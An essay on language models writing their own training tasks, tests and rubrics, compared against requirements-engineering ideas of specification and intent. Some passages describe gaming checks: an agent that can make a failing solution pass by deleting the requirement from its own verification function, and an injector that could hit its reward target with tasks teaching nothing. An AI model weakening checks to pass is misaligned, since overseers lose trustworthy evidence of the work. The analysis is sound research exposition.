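# When models write the specifications they are trained to satisfy

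## Requirements, specifications and self-written tasks

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn first by predicting text and later by practising on tasks. People wrote most of those tasks at first, but language models increasingly write them, along with the tests or marking criteria used to judge whether an attempt succeeds. The same model or a successor then trains on these tasks.

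A self-written task amounts to a small specification, since it fixes what will count as a right answer. Software engineers have long known that a specification can be clear and consistent but still wrong, so that a program can satisfy it and be useless to the people who ordered it. Requirements engineering, a branch of software engineering, studies how this happens. Its evidence comes from customers, analysts and programmers, so that evidence applies to models only by analogy, though the field's vocabulary carries over more easily.

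### Training against a verifier

The practice stage uses reinforcement learning. A model, called the solver, makes several attempts at a task. A verifier, which can be a program that runs tests, a proof checker or a second model acting as judge, gives each attempt a numerical score called the reward. Training then adjusts the solver's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely.

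In one common version, the push each attempt receives is its reward minus the group's average reward. Say a solver writes eight programs for one task, and four pass (reward 1) while four fail (reward 0). The average is 0.5, so each passing program gets a push of +0.5 and each failing program gets −0.5. If two of the passing programs are fast and two are slow, all four still get +0.5, because the reward depends only on what the verifier checks, which here is the output.

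A quality may persist even when training doesn't reward it. For example, a solver may have learned to write fast programs from the human code it was trained on earlier, and may keep doing so. But without a reward for speed, further training can weaken that habit wherever a slow program is easier to get right.

*SpecCoder* (2026), a method for training models to write code from requirements, uses the fraction of available tests that a program passes as the reward, so a program can receive a partial reward. *SpecCoder* treats this fraction as approximate because the tests may not cover the whole requirement.

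When a model also writes the task, it acts as the proposer, and the verifier can be no better than the test the proposer supplied. Models also write specifications for more than small exercises. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) prompted a language model to specify a coding agent, a program that takes a task in plain language and writes or changes code to carry it out. Anthropic's Claude Code built an agent from the resulting 926-word specification, and that agent then built a second one from the same document. Both agents satisfied the specification, but this does not show whether it covers what a user of the agent would care about.

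### Requirement, specification and domain assumption

The field's two main terms, "specification" and "requirement", each have more than one meaning. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports that specialists at a September 2025 seminar disagreed about what a specification is. Some meant a description of expected behaviour, while others would count nearly any software artefact, including code. The IEEE 610.12 standard, which Lauenroth quotes, applies "requirement" both to what a user needs and to what a contract or specification imposes.

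A stricter usage goes back to the software theorists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. A requirement is something people want to be true in the world once a system is in use. A specification is the statement someone judges a solution against. It can be a text, a set of tests, a formal condition or a rubric (a weighted list of criteria that a judging model uses to score an open-ended answer). A domain assumption links the two and is something that holds in the world whether or not anybody builds the system.

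A lift example from *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) shows why the third idea is necessary. Passengers want the car to stop at the floor. The control software can't access the car's position directly. It has access only to a sensor and a motor switch, so its specification is limited to switching the motor off when the sensor comes on. Two facts about the equipment connect this rule to what the passengers want. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops, so it stops a quarter of an inch short, which is close enough. If wear lets the car coast 12 inches instead, it overshoots the floor by nearly 4 inches even though the software still meets its specification.

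Zave and Jackson put the general relation into one line in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997):

K, S ⊢ R

K stands for the domain assumptions (they say "domain knowledge"), S for the specification and R for the requirements, and ⊢ means that what is on its right can be proved from what is on its left. Zave says the framework makes it possible to determine exactly what it means to complete requirements engineering successfully. The proof is only one of five conditions, which Jureta (2015) quotes in full in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*. S must refer only to things the machine shares with its surroundings, as the lift rule does. S and K must also be consistent, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a self-contradictory specification would "prove" every requirement.

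The other two conditions need what Zave and Jackson call informal checks. Somebody must check with the customer that R expresses everything the customer wants from the project, and somebody must check that K is true. So even in the most formal account the field has, the proof begins only after people have settled what they want and how their world works, and a flawless proof is worth little if K is false or R is incomplete. K can also be true in one place and false in another. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, describes a door that opens with a password. It keeps strangers out of an office where staff guard their passwords, but fails in a care home where residents share theirs because they cannot remember them.

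Requirements can also be functional or non-functional. Functional requirements concern what a system does, such as the output it gives for an input. Non-functional requirements concern how well, or within what limits, it does it, such as its speed, security or ease of maintenance. The border is partly a matter of convenience. Jackson counts "the doors should begin to open within 0.5 secs" as functional, and thinks others don't count such timing rules as functional only because they are hard to formalise.

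Jureta raises a deeper problem with the plain condition. All specifications that entail R satisfy it equally well, but finding the fastest or most maintainable system requires comparing several. A numerical limit ("a million rows in under a minute") does fit the condition, but somebody has to think of the number and write it down.

Requirements elicitation is the work of finding out what people want, by interview, observation or trial, and writing it down. This is difficult. Easterbrook observes that people asked what they need often reply with a design for the system, and that users who see an early prototype usually think of new things they would like it to do. Some of what matters may not come up in either way because it is tacit knowledge, which people have but do not mention, since it seems obvious or is hard to put into words.

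### Two kinds of check, two kinds of fault

In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished verification from validation, two activities that people in the field tended to treat as one. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes his question for verification, "am I building the product right?", and for validation, "am I building the right product?" Pezzè and Young (2008) explain in *A Framework for Test and Analysis* why the two need different methods. Verification compares one description with another, such as a program with its specification, and should leave no room for disagreement if the specification is precise enough. Validation compares a description with people's actual needs, which requires human judgment, so people may disagree about the result. They call a system dependable if it conforms to its specification and useful if it meets its real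 goals.

The verifier in reinforcement learning does verification, as its name suggests. Nothing in the training loop performs validation unless somebody adds it.

A specification is valid if it is well formed, consistent and possible to satisfy. It is faithful if the solutions it accepts are the ones that the people concerned would accept. Boehm's "validation" is a check for faithfulness, so a specification can be valid in the sense used here without having been validated in his. An unfaithful specification may accept wrong solutions (too weak), reject right ones (too strong), or both.

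A valid specification is not necessarily faithful to the intended task. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a formal specification that GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and allowed no repeats. The specification was well formed, and expert reviewers had rated it "strong". But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because it does not require every shared element to appear in the result.

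A specification can also be faithful without being valid, though this is rarer. Suppose the sales department insists that no customer appear twice in a table, and the legal department insists that no row ever be removed from it. A specification containing both demands is faithful, because it accepts exactly what the two departments together would accept. But once the table contains a duplicate, the specification is impossible to satisfy. An automatic filter would discard the task as broken, while a human analyst would bring the two departments together to resolve the conflict.

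### The duplicate customer records

A sales manager asks for a program to "remove duplicate customer records". A model turns the request into a task and writes a test, which runs the program on these five rows:

| Row | Name | E-mail | Phone | Last updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Ruiz | ana@mail | 555-0101 | 2019 |
| 2 | Ben Cole | ben@mail | 555-0102 | 2024 |
| 3 | Chen Li | chen@mail | 555-0103 | 2023 |
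| 4 | Ana Ruiz | ana@mail | 555-0144 | 2025 |
| 5 | Ben Cole | ben@mail | 555-0102 | 2024 |

The test accepts the program if it returns three rows, one for each e-mail address. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement R is that each customer appears once, the specification S is one row per address, and the assumption K connecting them is that each customer has exactly one address and shares it with nobody. K fails for a married couple who share an address, and the table will omit one of them. If K holds, the specification is valid, but it still leaves out three things that the manager would want.

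The first is which record to keep. Lahiri uses a similar example to show how ambiguous a short request can be. Removing duplicates from a list of numbers may mean keeping one copy of each number or deleting every number that occurs more than once. The five-row test rules out the second reading, which would leave only Chen Li, but it doesn't determine which Ana Ruiz record to keep. A program that keeps the first one it finds passes the test and leaves the company with a phone number from 2019.

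A stricter test could do more harm. If the model had produced the expected rows by running its own program, and that program kept first records, the test would be too strong, because it would reject a solution that kept Ana's current number, and too weak, because it would accept one that kept her old number. The manager may never have noticed any ambiguity, because everyone in her office knows that the newest record counts. Frattini, Montgomery and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Quality Research*, cite with approval the view that ambiguity depends on a text's readers as well as the text, and here the reader is a model instead of one of her colleagues.

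The second loss is speed, a non-functional requirement. The simplest program compares every row with every other, which takes 10 comparisons for five rows and about 500 billion for a million. At ten million comparisons a second, the million rows would take about 14 hours. A program that keeps an index of the addresses it has already seen needs about a million look-ups and finishes in seconds, though on five rows the two programs would seem equally fast.

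Choices of this sort are common in model-written code. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) examined code for 180 ambiguous programming prompts and counted 676 decisions in the code that the prompts had not stated, an average of 3.8 per task. Decisions about performance appeared in 76% of the tasks, and one of the paper's examples is this same choice between an index and a comparison of every pair. Because Wu deliberately picked ambiguous prompts, the average does not generalize to all requests.

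The third loss is a legal duty. Suppose the company is a lender and the law requires it to keep an audit trail, a record of who deleted what and when. The old database software logged every deletion automatically, so the manager has never had to think about the audit trail and does not mention it. The new program returns a clean table and passes, although it writes no log.

These losses need different fixes. One more line in the test would correct the choice of record, if someone knows which record is right. A larger table and a time limit would expose the slow program. But no table, however large, would reveal the missing audit trail, because the test checks only the returned rows. To test for the trail, the writer must already know about the law.

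Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, separates implicit context, which one could in principle infer from other information, from tacit context, which no document records and which people often cannot articulate even to themselves. The audit duty involves both. A model that knew the company's trade and country might infer the duty from the public statute, but the manager's reliance on the old software is not recorded anywhere. *FM-Agent* (2026), a system in which language models write specifications for the parts of large programs, has a similar limit. The models can draw on published standards for common kinds of system, but developers may have to write down the background knowledge for new ones.

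In self-written tasks, the proposer often invents both the request and the test, and nobody is waiting for the program. This has no close counterpart when humans write specifications. The specification then has to be faithful to what people will want when they later make similar requests of the trained model, and no analyst can interview those people during training.

### The question and three answers

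How do the specifications that models write for training differ from what people would want, and which kinds of intent are most likely to be missing? One view is that automatic checks are enough, because running the tests, checking the proofs and discarding defective tasks leaves tasks good enough to learn from. A second is that intent is lost before any check runs, because the task and its test are made from a text that omits what people leave unsaid. A third is that models can supply the missing intent themselves, by inferring it from the large amount of human work in their training data or by asking the people concerned.

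## How models write the tasks they are trained on

A training task needs a description of what the solver should do and a check of whether the solver did it. In the duplicate-records example, one model wrote both from the sales manager's request. Published systems divide the work in other ways, and they differ most in where the check comes from. It can come from running a program, from a vote among the solver's own answers, from tests that people wrote years earlier, from a proof checker or from the model itself.

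Several of these systems also train the proposer, rewarding it for tasks that the solver can do some of the time. None of the published reward formulas has a term for whether anybody would want the task done. People's preferences can therefore influence the tasks only through other parts of the system, such as a prompt, a set of starting problems or an old test suite.

Even systems that advertise "zero data" have parts like these. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026), a survey of such methods, sorts them into five levels. At the lowest level, a person supplies an answer or a judgment for every training task. At the highest, an idealised loop, the tasks, rewards and solver all change together while people set goals and safety limits. Yang and colleagues point out that the levels track only the work people must keep doing during training, so a system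 near the top may still depend on human-written data, tools and objectives.

An early example is asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues published in 2018. One copy of an agent made changes in a simple simulated world, and a second copy had to repeat or undo them. The first copy received more reward when the second took longer. Self-Instruct (2022) started from 175 tasks written by people and had a language model write thousands more. In Constitutional AI (2022), Anthropic replaced many human judgments of a model's answers with judgments by a model that followed a written list of principles. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) describes the current practice of letting a model reward itself as an extension of that work.

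### A program that supplies its own answer

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model as both proposer and solver of small programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. The solver sees some of these parts and has to work out the rest, which gives three types of task:

- In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
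- In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that produces it. Any input that works will do, because different inputs can lead to the same output.
- In an induction task, it sees several pairs of inputs and outputs, together with a short message in words, and writes the program.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only a program and an input. Python then runs the program, and its output becomes the right answer. Suppose the proposer writes a program that keeps the first record for each e-mail address and applies it to the five customer rows. Python returns three rows, with Ana Ruiz's phone number from 2019, so a solver that predicts her 2025 number is wrong. This is faithful as a deduction task because the solver only has to predict what the program does, regardless of which customer records anyone would want to keep.

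Induction tasks leave more room for error. The proposer receives a program from the store of earlier tasks and writes new inputs for it and a message about it, and Python supplies the outputs. The solver sees the message and half of the input-output pairs, and must write a program that also gives the right outputs for the hidden half. The message is needed because infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, but Zhao and colleagues place no constraints on it. If the message is "keep the newest record" and the stored program keeps the first, a solver that follows the message fails wherever the two rules give different results.

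Before a task enters the store, it has to pass three automatic checks. The program must run and return something, it must avoid certain packages that could damage the machine, and it must return the same output on a second run. A proposal that fails scores −1. For the rest, the proposer's reward r depends on the solve rate s:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

r = 1 − s otherwise

With eight attempts per task, a task that the solver gets right once earns a reward of 0.875, and one that it gets right seven times earns 0.125. Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward and liken it to the one in asymmetric self-play. Giving zero to tasks that the solver always or never gets right makes sense under the group-average method described earlier, because when all attempts get the same score, every score equals the average and training neither reinforces nor discourages any attempt.

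People play a small part in this process. Training began with one puzzle, a program that returns its input unchanged, though Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it. They also wrote the prompts, the list of forbidden packages and the reward rule. The base model had already learned from human text and code.

### A vote in place of an answer

Most questions do not come with a program that computes the answer. For mathematics questions written in words, *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the most common answer among the solver's own attempts. It trains two copies of one base model in turn, one as the proposer (called the Challenger) and one as the solver. The proposer is prompted to act as a competition problem-setter and aim for questions that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.

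The solver answers each question ten times, and its commonest answer becomes the pseudo-label, the answer that the system treats as correct. If a is the share of attempts that agree with the pseudo-label, the proposer earns

r = 1 − 2|a − ½|

This gives 1 when five of the ten attempts agree, 0.6 when three or seven agree, and 0 when all ten do. To penalize repetition, the system groups similarly worded questions within each batch and subtracts each group's share of the batch from its questions' scores. A question loses 0.25 if its group makes up a quarter of the batch. The total cannot fall below zero, and a badly formatted question scores zero.

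Huang and colleagues justify the reward's peak at one half with a lower bound on how much a solver still has to learn. If the solver has probability p of answering a question correctly, its distance from the best possible solver is at least p(1 − p)/2β², where β is a constant of the training method. This bound is largest at p = ½. However, p is the chance of a correct answer, while the reward measures agreement among the solver's answers, and the two differ whenever the most common answer is wrong.

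To build a training set, the proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree. The solver then receives a reward of 1 for matching the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. This can train the solver towards an answer it gave in only three of ten attempts. Huang and colleagues set the lower limit partly as quality control, since low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or badly posed. But if six answers follow one reading of an ambiguous question and four follow another, the system still keeps the question, the proposer receives a reward of 0.8, and the reading with six votes is treated as correct.

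Using separate models for the two roles made the pseudo-labels more accurate. When Huang and colleagues had one model do both, 63.4% of its pseudo-labels were correct after the first round, compared with 71.0% with two models. They suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) also changes the vote, but in a different way, and rewards the proposer when different solvers disagree with one another.

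Apart from the base model's training data, the only human input in *R-Zero* is the prompts and the rules, and people write none of the questions or answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method to fields where answers are clearly right or wrong, which excludes creative writing and dialogue.

### Tests that people had already written

Real software projects usually come with tests, and Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, built tasks from them. They gave a model a repository, meaning a project's files together with the software needed to run it. The model has two roles. As the injector it breaks the project, and as the solver it repairs it. Nobody tells the injector which tests exist or how to run them, so it has to explore the project and find out. It then hands in five files:

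- a test script, which runs the tests it has chosen
- a list of test files, which the system restores to their original state before grading, so that the solver cannot pass by editing them
- a parser, which turns the test output into a list of passes and failures
- a bug patch, which contains the changes that break the code
- a test-weakening patch, which deletes or loosens tests that would have caught the bug

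The test-weakening patch first hides the bug, imitating a real project whose existing tests have missed a bug. The system then reverses the patch, so it shows the deleted tests as lines to restore, and gives the reversed patch to the solver as the specification. The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass after its repair and −1 otherwise.

If the lender's customer software were one of these repositories and had a test requiring the newest record to survive, the injector could remove the code that compares dates and delete the test. The solver would see the deleted test and have to restore the behaviour. It would learn the rule about the newest record because someone at the company had once written a test for it. The need for an audit trail would still be invisible to the solver if nobody had written a test for that.

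The system runs seven consistency checks on each set of files. Three check that the test files exist in the original project and include every file the weakening patch touches, that the parser works, and that enough tests pass on the original code. Two require the bug to change a minimum number of files and break a minimum number of tests. Another confirms that the weakening patch hides some failures. The last, which Wei and colleagues call inverse mutation testing, restores one broken file at a time and reruns the tests. If restoring a file doesn't make at least one failing test pass, that file was not part of the bug, and the system rejects the whole set.

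The injector's reward again depends on the solve rate s:

r = −1 if a consistency check fails

r = −α if s = 0 or s = 1

r = 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise

Wei and colleagues set α to 0.8 and usually let the solver try each bug eight times. The injector's reward is 0.775 if one attempt succeeds, 0.1 if four do, and −0.125 if five do. Very hard bugs are risky for the injector because its reward is −0.8 if every attempt fails. For a bug with a true solve rate of 10%, the chance of that is 43%, and the injector's average reward is about 0.05, compared with about 0.34 for a bug with a true solve rate of 20%. Wei and colleagues put the best target at a solve rate of around 20%, and note that a clever enough injector could reach it with tasks that teach the solver nothing.

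This formula hardly mattered. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with a plain +1 for passing the consistency checks and −1 for failing them, the solver was almost as good. They suspect that the injector can learn too little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. The prompt's instructions mattered more. An injector told only to introduce bugs tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. The best results came from mixing two more detailed prompts, one to remove large pieces of code and another to undo changes from the project's history. The system also turns failed repairs into new bugs for the solver to fix.

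The solver never gets a description of the bug in ordinary language, although users of coding assistants normally write one. Wei and colleagues left it out because the quality of such descriptions is hard to judge automatically, and because well-written bug reports are scarce compared with the number of bugs a model can inject. In an appendix, they also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language without constant contact with human writing. They argue that nothing keeps two copies of a model using human language if they only have to understand each other.

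These tasks have no description that could contradict the check, so they avoid one fault of the induction tasks in *Absolute Zero*. But the solver gets no practice in working out what a person meant by a request.

### Formal specifications and a proof checker

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) has the proposer write formal specifications for Rust programs instead of tests. A formal specification states which inputs the program may receive and what must be true of its output. The solver writes the program and any necessary proof steps, and a proof checker called Verus determines whether the program meets the specification. If Verus accepts the program, it meets the specification for every permitted input.

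Verus proves only that the program meets the specification, whereas the proof in Zave and Jackson's formula derives the requirement from the specification. A formal specification for the duplicate records might require that no two rows of the output share an e-mail address. A program that returns an empty table for every input would meet it, just as an empty list met the GPT-4 specification that Lahiri discusses.

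Verus never accepts a program that breaks the specification, but it may fail to confirm one that meets it. Because some rejected attempts may therefore be correct, Wilf and colleagues do not penalise them. Instead, they train the solver to imitate verified solutions, using at most one per problem.

Wilf and colleagues steer the proposer through its prompt, without rewarding it or changing its parameters. The solver tries each specification ten times, and its success rate determines the specification's label: easy if at least 80% of attempts succeed, medium from 20% up to 80%, hard if some succeed but fewer than 20%, and impossible if none do. The prompt shows twelve earlier specifications, three with each label, and asks for a new one at a stated level. As the solver improves, the labels change, and so do the proposals. The prompt controls difficulty only loosely. Specifications that the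 proposer wrote to be easy had an average solve rate of 55%, and those it wrote to be hard had 36%.

A filter then removes duplicates and uses Verus to check that each specification is well formed. Only 47.7% of the distinct proposals passed. The filter reduced the computation needed for training without changing what the solver learned, because no program could have satisfied a malformed specification. It tests one part of validity and does not test faithfulness.

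Human intent enters through the seed problems. One seed set has 274 specifications derived from programming problems written by people. The system never trains on human solutions to these problems, but it bases every later specification on examples from that set or from earlier rounds.

### Revising the task and its check together

In every system described so far except *R-Zero*, some part of the check is outside the model's control once a task exists. That part is Python's output, the original tests or the rules of Verus. *R-Zero* relies on the solver's own votes. Commercial laboratories also use pipelines in which a model writes the task, the solution and the check, and may change any of them until all three agree.

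The Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2025) trained its model DeepSeek-V3.2 on about 85,000 tasks for agents, which are models that act through tools. Models wrote more of some tasks than of others. For 24,667 coding tasks, the company collected problem reports and their fixes from the code-sharing site GitHub. An agent set up the software for each task, and DeepSeek kept the task only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests.

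An agent wrote the questions and answers for 50,275 search tasks from what it found on the web. Other agents then tried to answer the questions. A final agent, which could also search, kept a question only if it could confirm the first agent's answer and show that all the others were wrong, so a question was dropped as too easy if any of the other agents got it right.

A model wrote everything in the smallest group, which has 4,417 tasks set in 1,827 artificial environments. Given a category such as trip planning, an agent gathers data from the internet into a database and writes tools to search it, such as a function that lists the hotels in a city. It then writes a simple task, a solution function that may use only those tools and ordinary logic, and a verification function that tests the result. If the solution fails, the agent changes either function until the solution passes. It then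 makes the task harder, updates both functions and adds tools if the existing ones are not enough.

One task produced this way is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that repeats no city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants must have at least four stars, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The limits are looser for cheaper hotels. DeepSeek builds tasks of this kind because a plan that meets all the requirements is hard to find but easy to check. The tasks also suit the method because the request states nearly everything needed to check the plan, whereas few people would describe the holiday they want so completely.

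The rule for settling disagreements is the weak point. When a solution fails its check, at least one of the two must be wrong, but the agent may change either. Suppose it had written a solution for the customer table that keeps the first record and a check that requires the newest. It could make the two agree by correcting the solution or by deleting the requirement from the check, but only correcting the solution would give the manager what she wants. If the agent had misunderstood the task from the start and written both functions to match, the solution would have passed its check and the agent would have revised nothing.

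Agreement shows that at least one solution passes, so the specification can be satisfied. A later filter also keeps only tasks that DeepSeek-V3.2 solved at least once in a hundred attempts. Neither step involves a person who might have wanted the trip. DeepSeek says that even for the tasks that use real tools, the prompts came from the internet or from a model, not from actual users. The company describes no reward for the agent that writes the tasks.

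A later pipeline changed both points. DeepSeek (2026) reports that it now trains DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to write better tasks, rewarding it for difficulty and correctness. Correctness means that there are no critical flaws among the problem, the environment and the verification system. DeepSeek describes these rewards in words, without a formula.

It also uses records of real work. Staff and outside partners use the model in their jobs and may send back records, complaints and cases where it failed. For coding tasks, the pipeline draws on such sessions, especially complex ones and ones that went badly, and on popular public projects from GitHub. Several agents then share the work:

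1. An agent checks that the project runs and that a program can test it, picks a starting point, and designs new pieces of work along with the points on which to evaluate them.
2. Another agent sets up the software, writes the tests and the task description, and removes anything that would give the solution away.
3. Several different agents attempt the task.
4. An inspection agent reads the task and the attempts. It looks for factual errors, faults in the environment, ways to cheat, and mismatches between the description and the evaluation points.
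5. If it finds a problem, a repair agent fixes it and sends the task back for another round.

The search for mismatches would catch a mismatch between "newest" in a message and "first" in its check, which *Absolute Zero* lets through. In Pezzè and Young's terms, the search is still verification, because it compares two descriptions that a model wrote. It would not catch the omission of the audit trail from both.

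The repair agent also adjusts evaluation points that turn out to be too easy or too difficult. This can change what a task demands for reasons unrelated to what anybody needs. For example, if most attempts failed a test with a million rows and a time limit, relaxing the limit would make the task better for training but further from what the manager needs. DeepSeek inspects approved tasks again whenever a new training run uses them, with the new attempts as evidence, so it may still find a flaw that the first solvers missed.

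### Rubrics for answers that no program can check

For an essay or a piece of advice, there is usually no test to run. A model can write a rubric instead, and a judging model then marks an answer on each criterion. If cₖ is the mark on criterion k (1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not) and wₖ is the weight of that criterion, the usual score is the weighted average:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

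Suppose the sales manager asks for a note telling her staff about the clean-up. A model writes three criteria: the note says how many records the program deleted (weight 3), says which of two matching records it keeps (weight 2) and avoids jargon (weight 1). A note that fails only the second criterion scores 4/6, or about 0.67. A note that prints a customer's private phone number loses no points for it, because no criterion mentions privacy.

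The request in such a task may come from a person or a model. DeepSeek used a separate rubric of this sort for each prompt in DeepSeek-V3.2's general tasks. Yang and colleagues describe several ways to produce these rubrics. A system called RaR derives the criteria from an expert's answer or another strong reference answer. OpenRubrics compares an answer that people or models preferred with one they rejected and writes down what separates the two. RLCF extracts a checklist from the instruction, then gives each item to a judging model or, where possible, a small program.

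These methods bring in different amounts of human intent. An expert's answer may contain things the person asking would never have thought to request, such as a warning about a drug interaction, and criteria based on that answer can include them. A model that writes a checklist from the instruction alone can draw only on that instruction and its general knowledge. Yang and colleagues place rubrics low on their ladder, at the level where the reward still rests on people's standards, because the criteria usually trace back to human answers, preferences or guidelines.

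Rubric writers often get no reward of their own, but this is changing. EvoRubrics, another system in the survey, trains the rubric writer together with the solver, and AMARIS revises its rubrics during training based on earlier attempts. *J-Zero* (2026) starts from a fixed set of preference pairs and trains a proposer, a solver and a judge together, including on tasks without checkable answers. The standard can therefore change while the solver is learning to meet it, as in DeepSeek's pipelines. But a verification function returns the same result each time it runs on the same answer, whereas a judging model's marks may vary.

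### The designs side by side

In the table, s is the solve rate.

| Design | Description of the task | Check | Proposer's reward | Where people enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Model writes a program and inputs, plus a message for induction tasks | Output from running the program | 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1 | Prompts, safety list, one optional seed puzzle |
| R-Zero | Model writes a question in words | Commonest of the solver's ten answers | Highest when half the answers agree, less a repetition penalty | Prompts |
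| Self-play SWE-RL | None in words; the solver sees the reversed test-weakening patch | The project's existing tests, which the model selects | −1 if invalid, −0.8 if s is 0 or 1, otherwise 1 − 1.8s | Code and tests in the repositories, detailed prompts |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | Model writes a formal specification | Verus, applying that specification | None; difficulty labels in the prompt | Seed problems |
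| DeepSeek-V3.2, artificial environments | Model | Model writes it and may revise it to fit the solution | None described | Web data |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, coding tasks | Model | Model writes it; other agents inspect and repair it | Difficulty and correctness, no formula | Work sessions from staff and partners, public projects |
| Model-written rubrics | Person or model | Judging model applies weighted criteria | Often none; some systems train the rubric writer | Expert answers, preferences, guidelines |

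## The view that automatic checks are enough

People who train models on tasks the models write themselves accept that some of those tasks are bad. They argue that humans also write bad tasks, and far too few tasks overall, and that a machine can catch the harmful faults by running a task or checking a proof.

*Socratic-SWE* (2026), a method for training coding agents on tasks derived from their own past attempts, starts from the premise that reinforcement learning needs many high-quality tasks and that software engineering has few. In *AutoGym*, Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026) complain that hand-built tasks are expensive, stay the same while models improve, and tend to leak into training data. Wei and colleagues argue that an agent trained on human problem reports and fixes mostly learns to replay and refine what developers did. They would rather follow AlphaZero, which reached superhuman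 strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, with only the rules as input.

Human-written tasks also contain errors. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from the histories of real software projects, are broken. If human-written tasks are this unreliable, a task that the model wrote itself and that has passed a strict check may well be better to learn from.

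### Practice with a proof checker

The cleanest evidence comes from Wilf and colleagues, because they checked solutions by proof instead of by tests. They trained a small model with 3 billion parameters, starting from their seed specifications. They then tested it on formal versions of two standard sets of programming exercises, MBPP (78 problems) and HumanEval (85 functions), which it had not practised on. The figures are the share of single attempts that Verus accepted:

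| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with worked examples, no training | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Training on the seed specifications only | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Training on seed and self-written specifications | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| The same, but keeping solutions that Verus rejected | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The last row is the best argument for strict checking. Without strict checking, training on thousands of self-written tasks worked no better than training on the seed problems alone, and the model did worse on HumanEval than if it had never trained on those tasks.

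In a second experiment, the model practised on the test specifications, without human solutions, and on new specifications it wrote from them. It scored 36.8% on MBPP, compared with 3.8% when it practised without the new ones, which gives the paper's headline figure of a 9.6-fold improvement. That ratio overstates the gain, because practice without new specifications did worse than prompting with no training.

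The training results depended on more than whether the solutions were correct. When Wilf and colleagues raised the number of new specifications per round from 4,000 to 32,000, the score on MBPP rose from 21.8% to 32.0%, but the score on HumanEval stayed at about 14%. Verus checked the solutions equally strictly in both cases. The more likely explanation is that the extra tasks resembled MBPP more than HumanEval. Earlier work had also found that training on these seed problems transferred poorly to HumanEval.

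### Practice on real software

Wei and colleagues used a larger model and more realistic problems. They trained Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, by self-play, starting from a version that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. They trained a comparison model in the same software environments with the same settings, but also gave it three things that self-play doesn't use, which were problem descriptions that people had written or edited, the matching tests, and the commands to run them.

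Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software problems that people screened for faults, and by 7.8 points on the 731 public problems of SWE-bench Pro. The self-play model stayed ahead of the comparison model throughout training. The standard error on SWE-bench Verified is about 2 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gain, though it could explain small differences between training methods.

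The benchmarks describe their problems in ordinary language, which the solver never saw in self-play. Wei and colleagues infer that the model had learned to write code that passes tests, rather than just getting used to one task format. A model that kept inventing new bugs also did better than one that trained only on bugs saved from earlier self-play.

This is strong evidence that a model can choose useful tasks, but weaker evidence that it can write the standard for judging them, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests. Wei and colleagues doubt that self-play can do without such material. They point out that someone who could interact only with Python might learn every detail of the language but not the much larger body of knowledge in real software.

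The gain may also depend on the starting model. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested its own version of the method on Qwen3-Coder-30B, using bugs based on 101 real problem reports. After a warm-up on another model's solutions and two rounds of self-play, the score on SWE-bench Pro rose only from 27.7% to 29.1%, a gain about as large as the spread between repeated evaluations of the same model. The two experiments differ in too many ways for this to count as a failed replication. For example, Code World Model had not yet had any reinforcement learning and may have had more room to improve.

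Liang and colleagues found one reason for the small gain. In a trial that gave the solver four attempts at each of 63 injected bugs, it failed every attempt on 47 and succeeded every time on three. Group-average training could learn only from the other 13, where results were mixed.

They therefore added a teacher, a stronger model whose parameters stay frozen. It fixed 17 of the 47 hopeless bugs at least once. Training then runs as follows:

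1. The injector breaks a project, and the system checks that the bug makes the target tests fail and leaves the others passing.
2. The solver and the teacher each make four attempts at a repair.
3. If the solver always fails and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the solver learns to imitate the teacher's successful repairs.
4. The solver tries again. Reinforcement learning uses the bugs that it now fixes some of the time, but less often than the teacher.
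5. The injector earns a reward if its bug was useful in step 3 or step 4.

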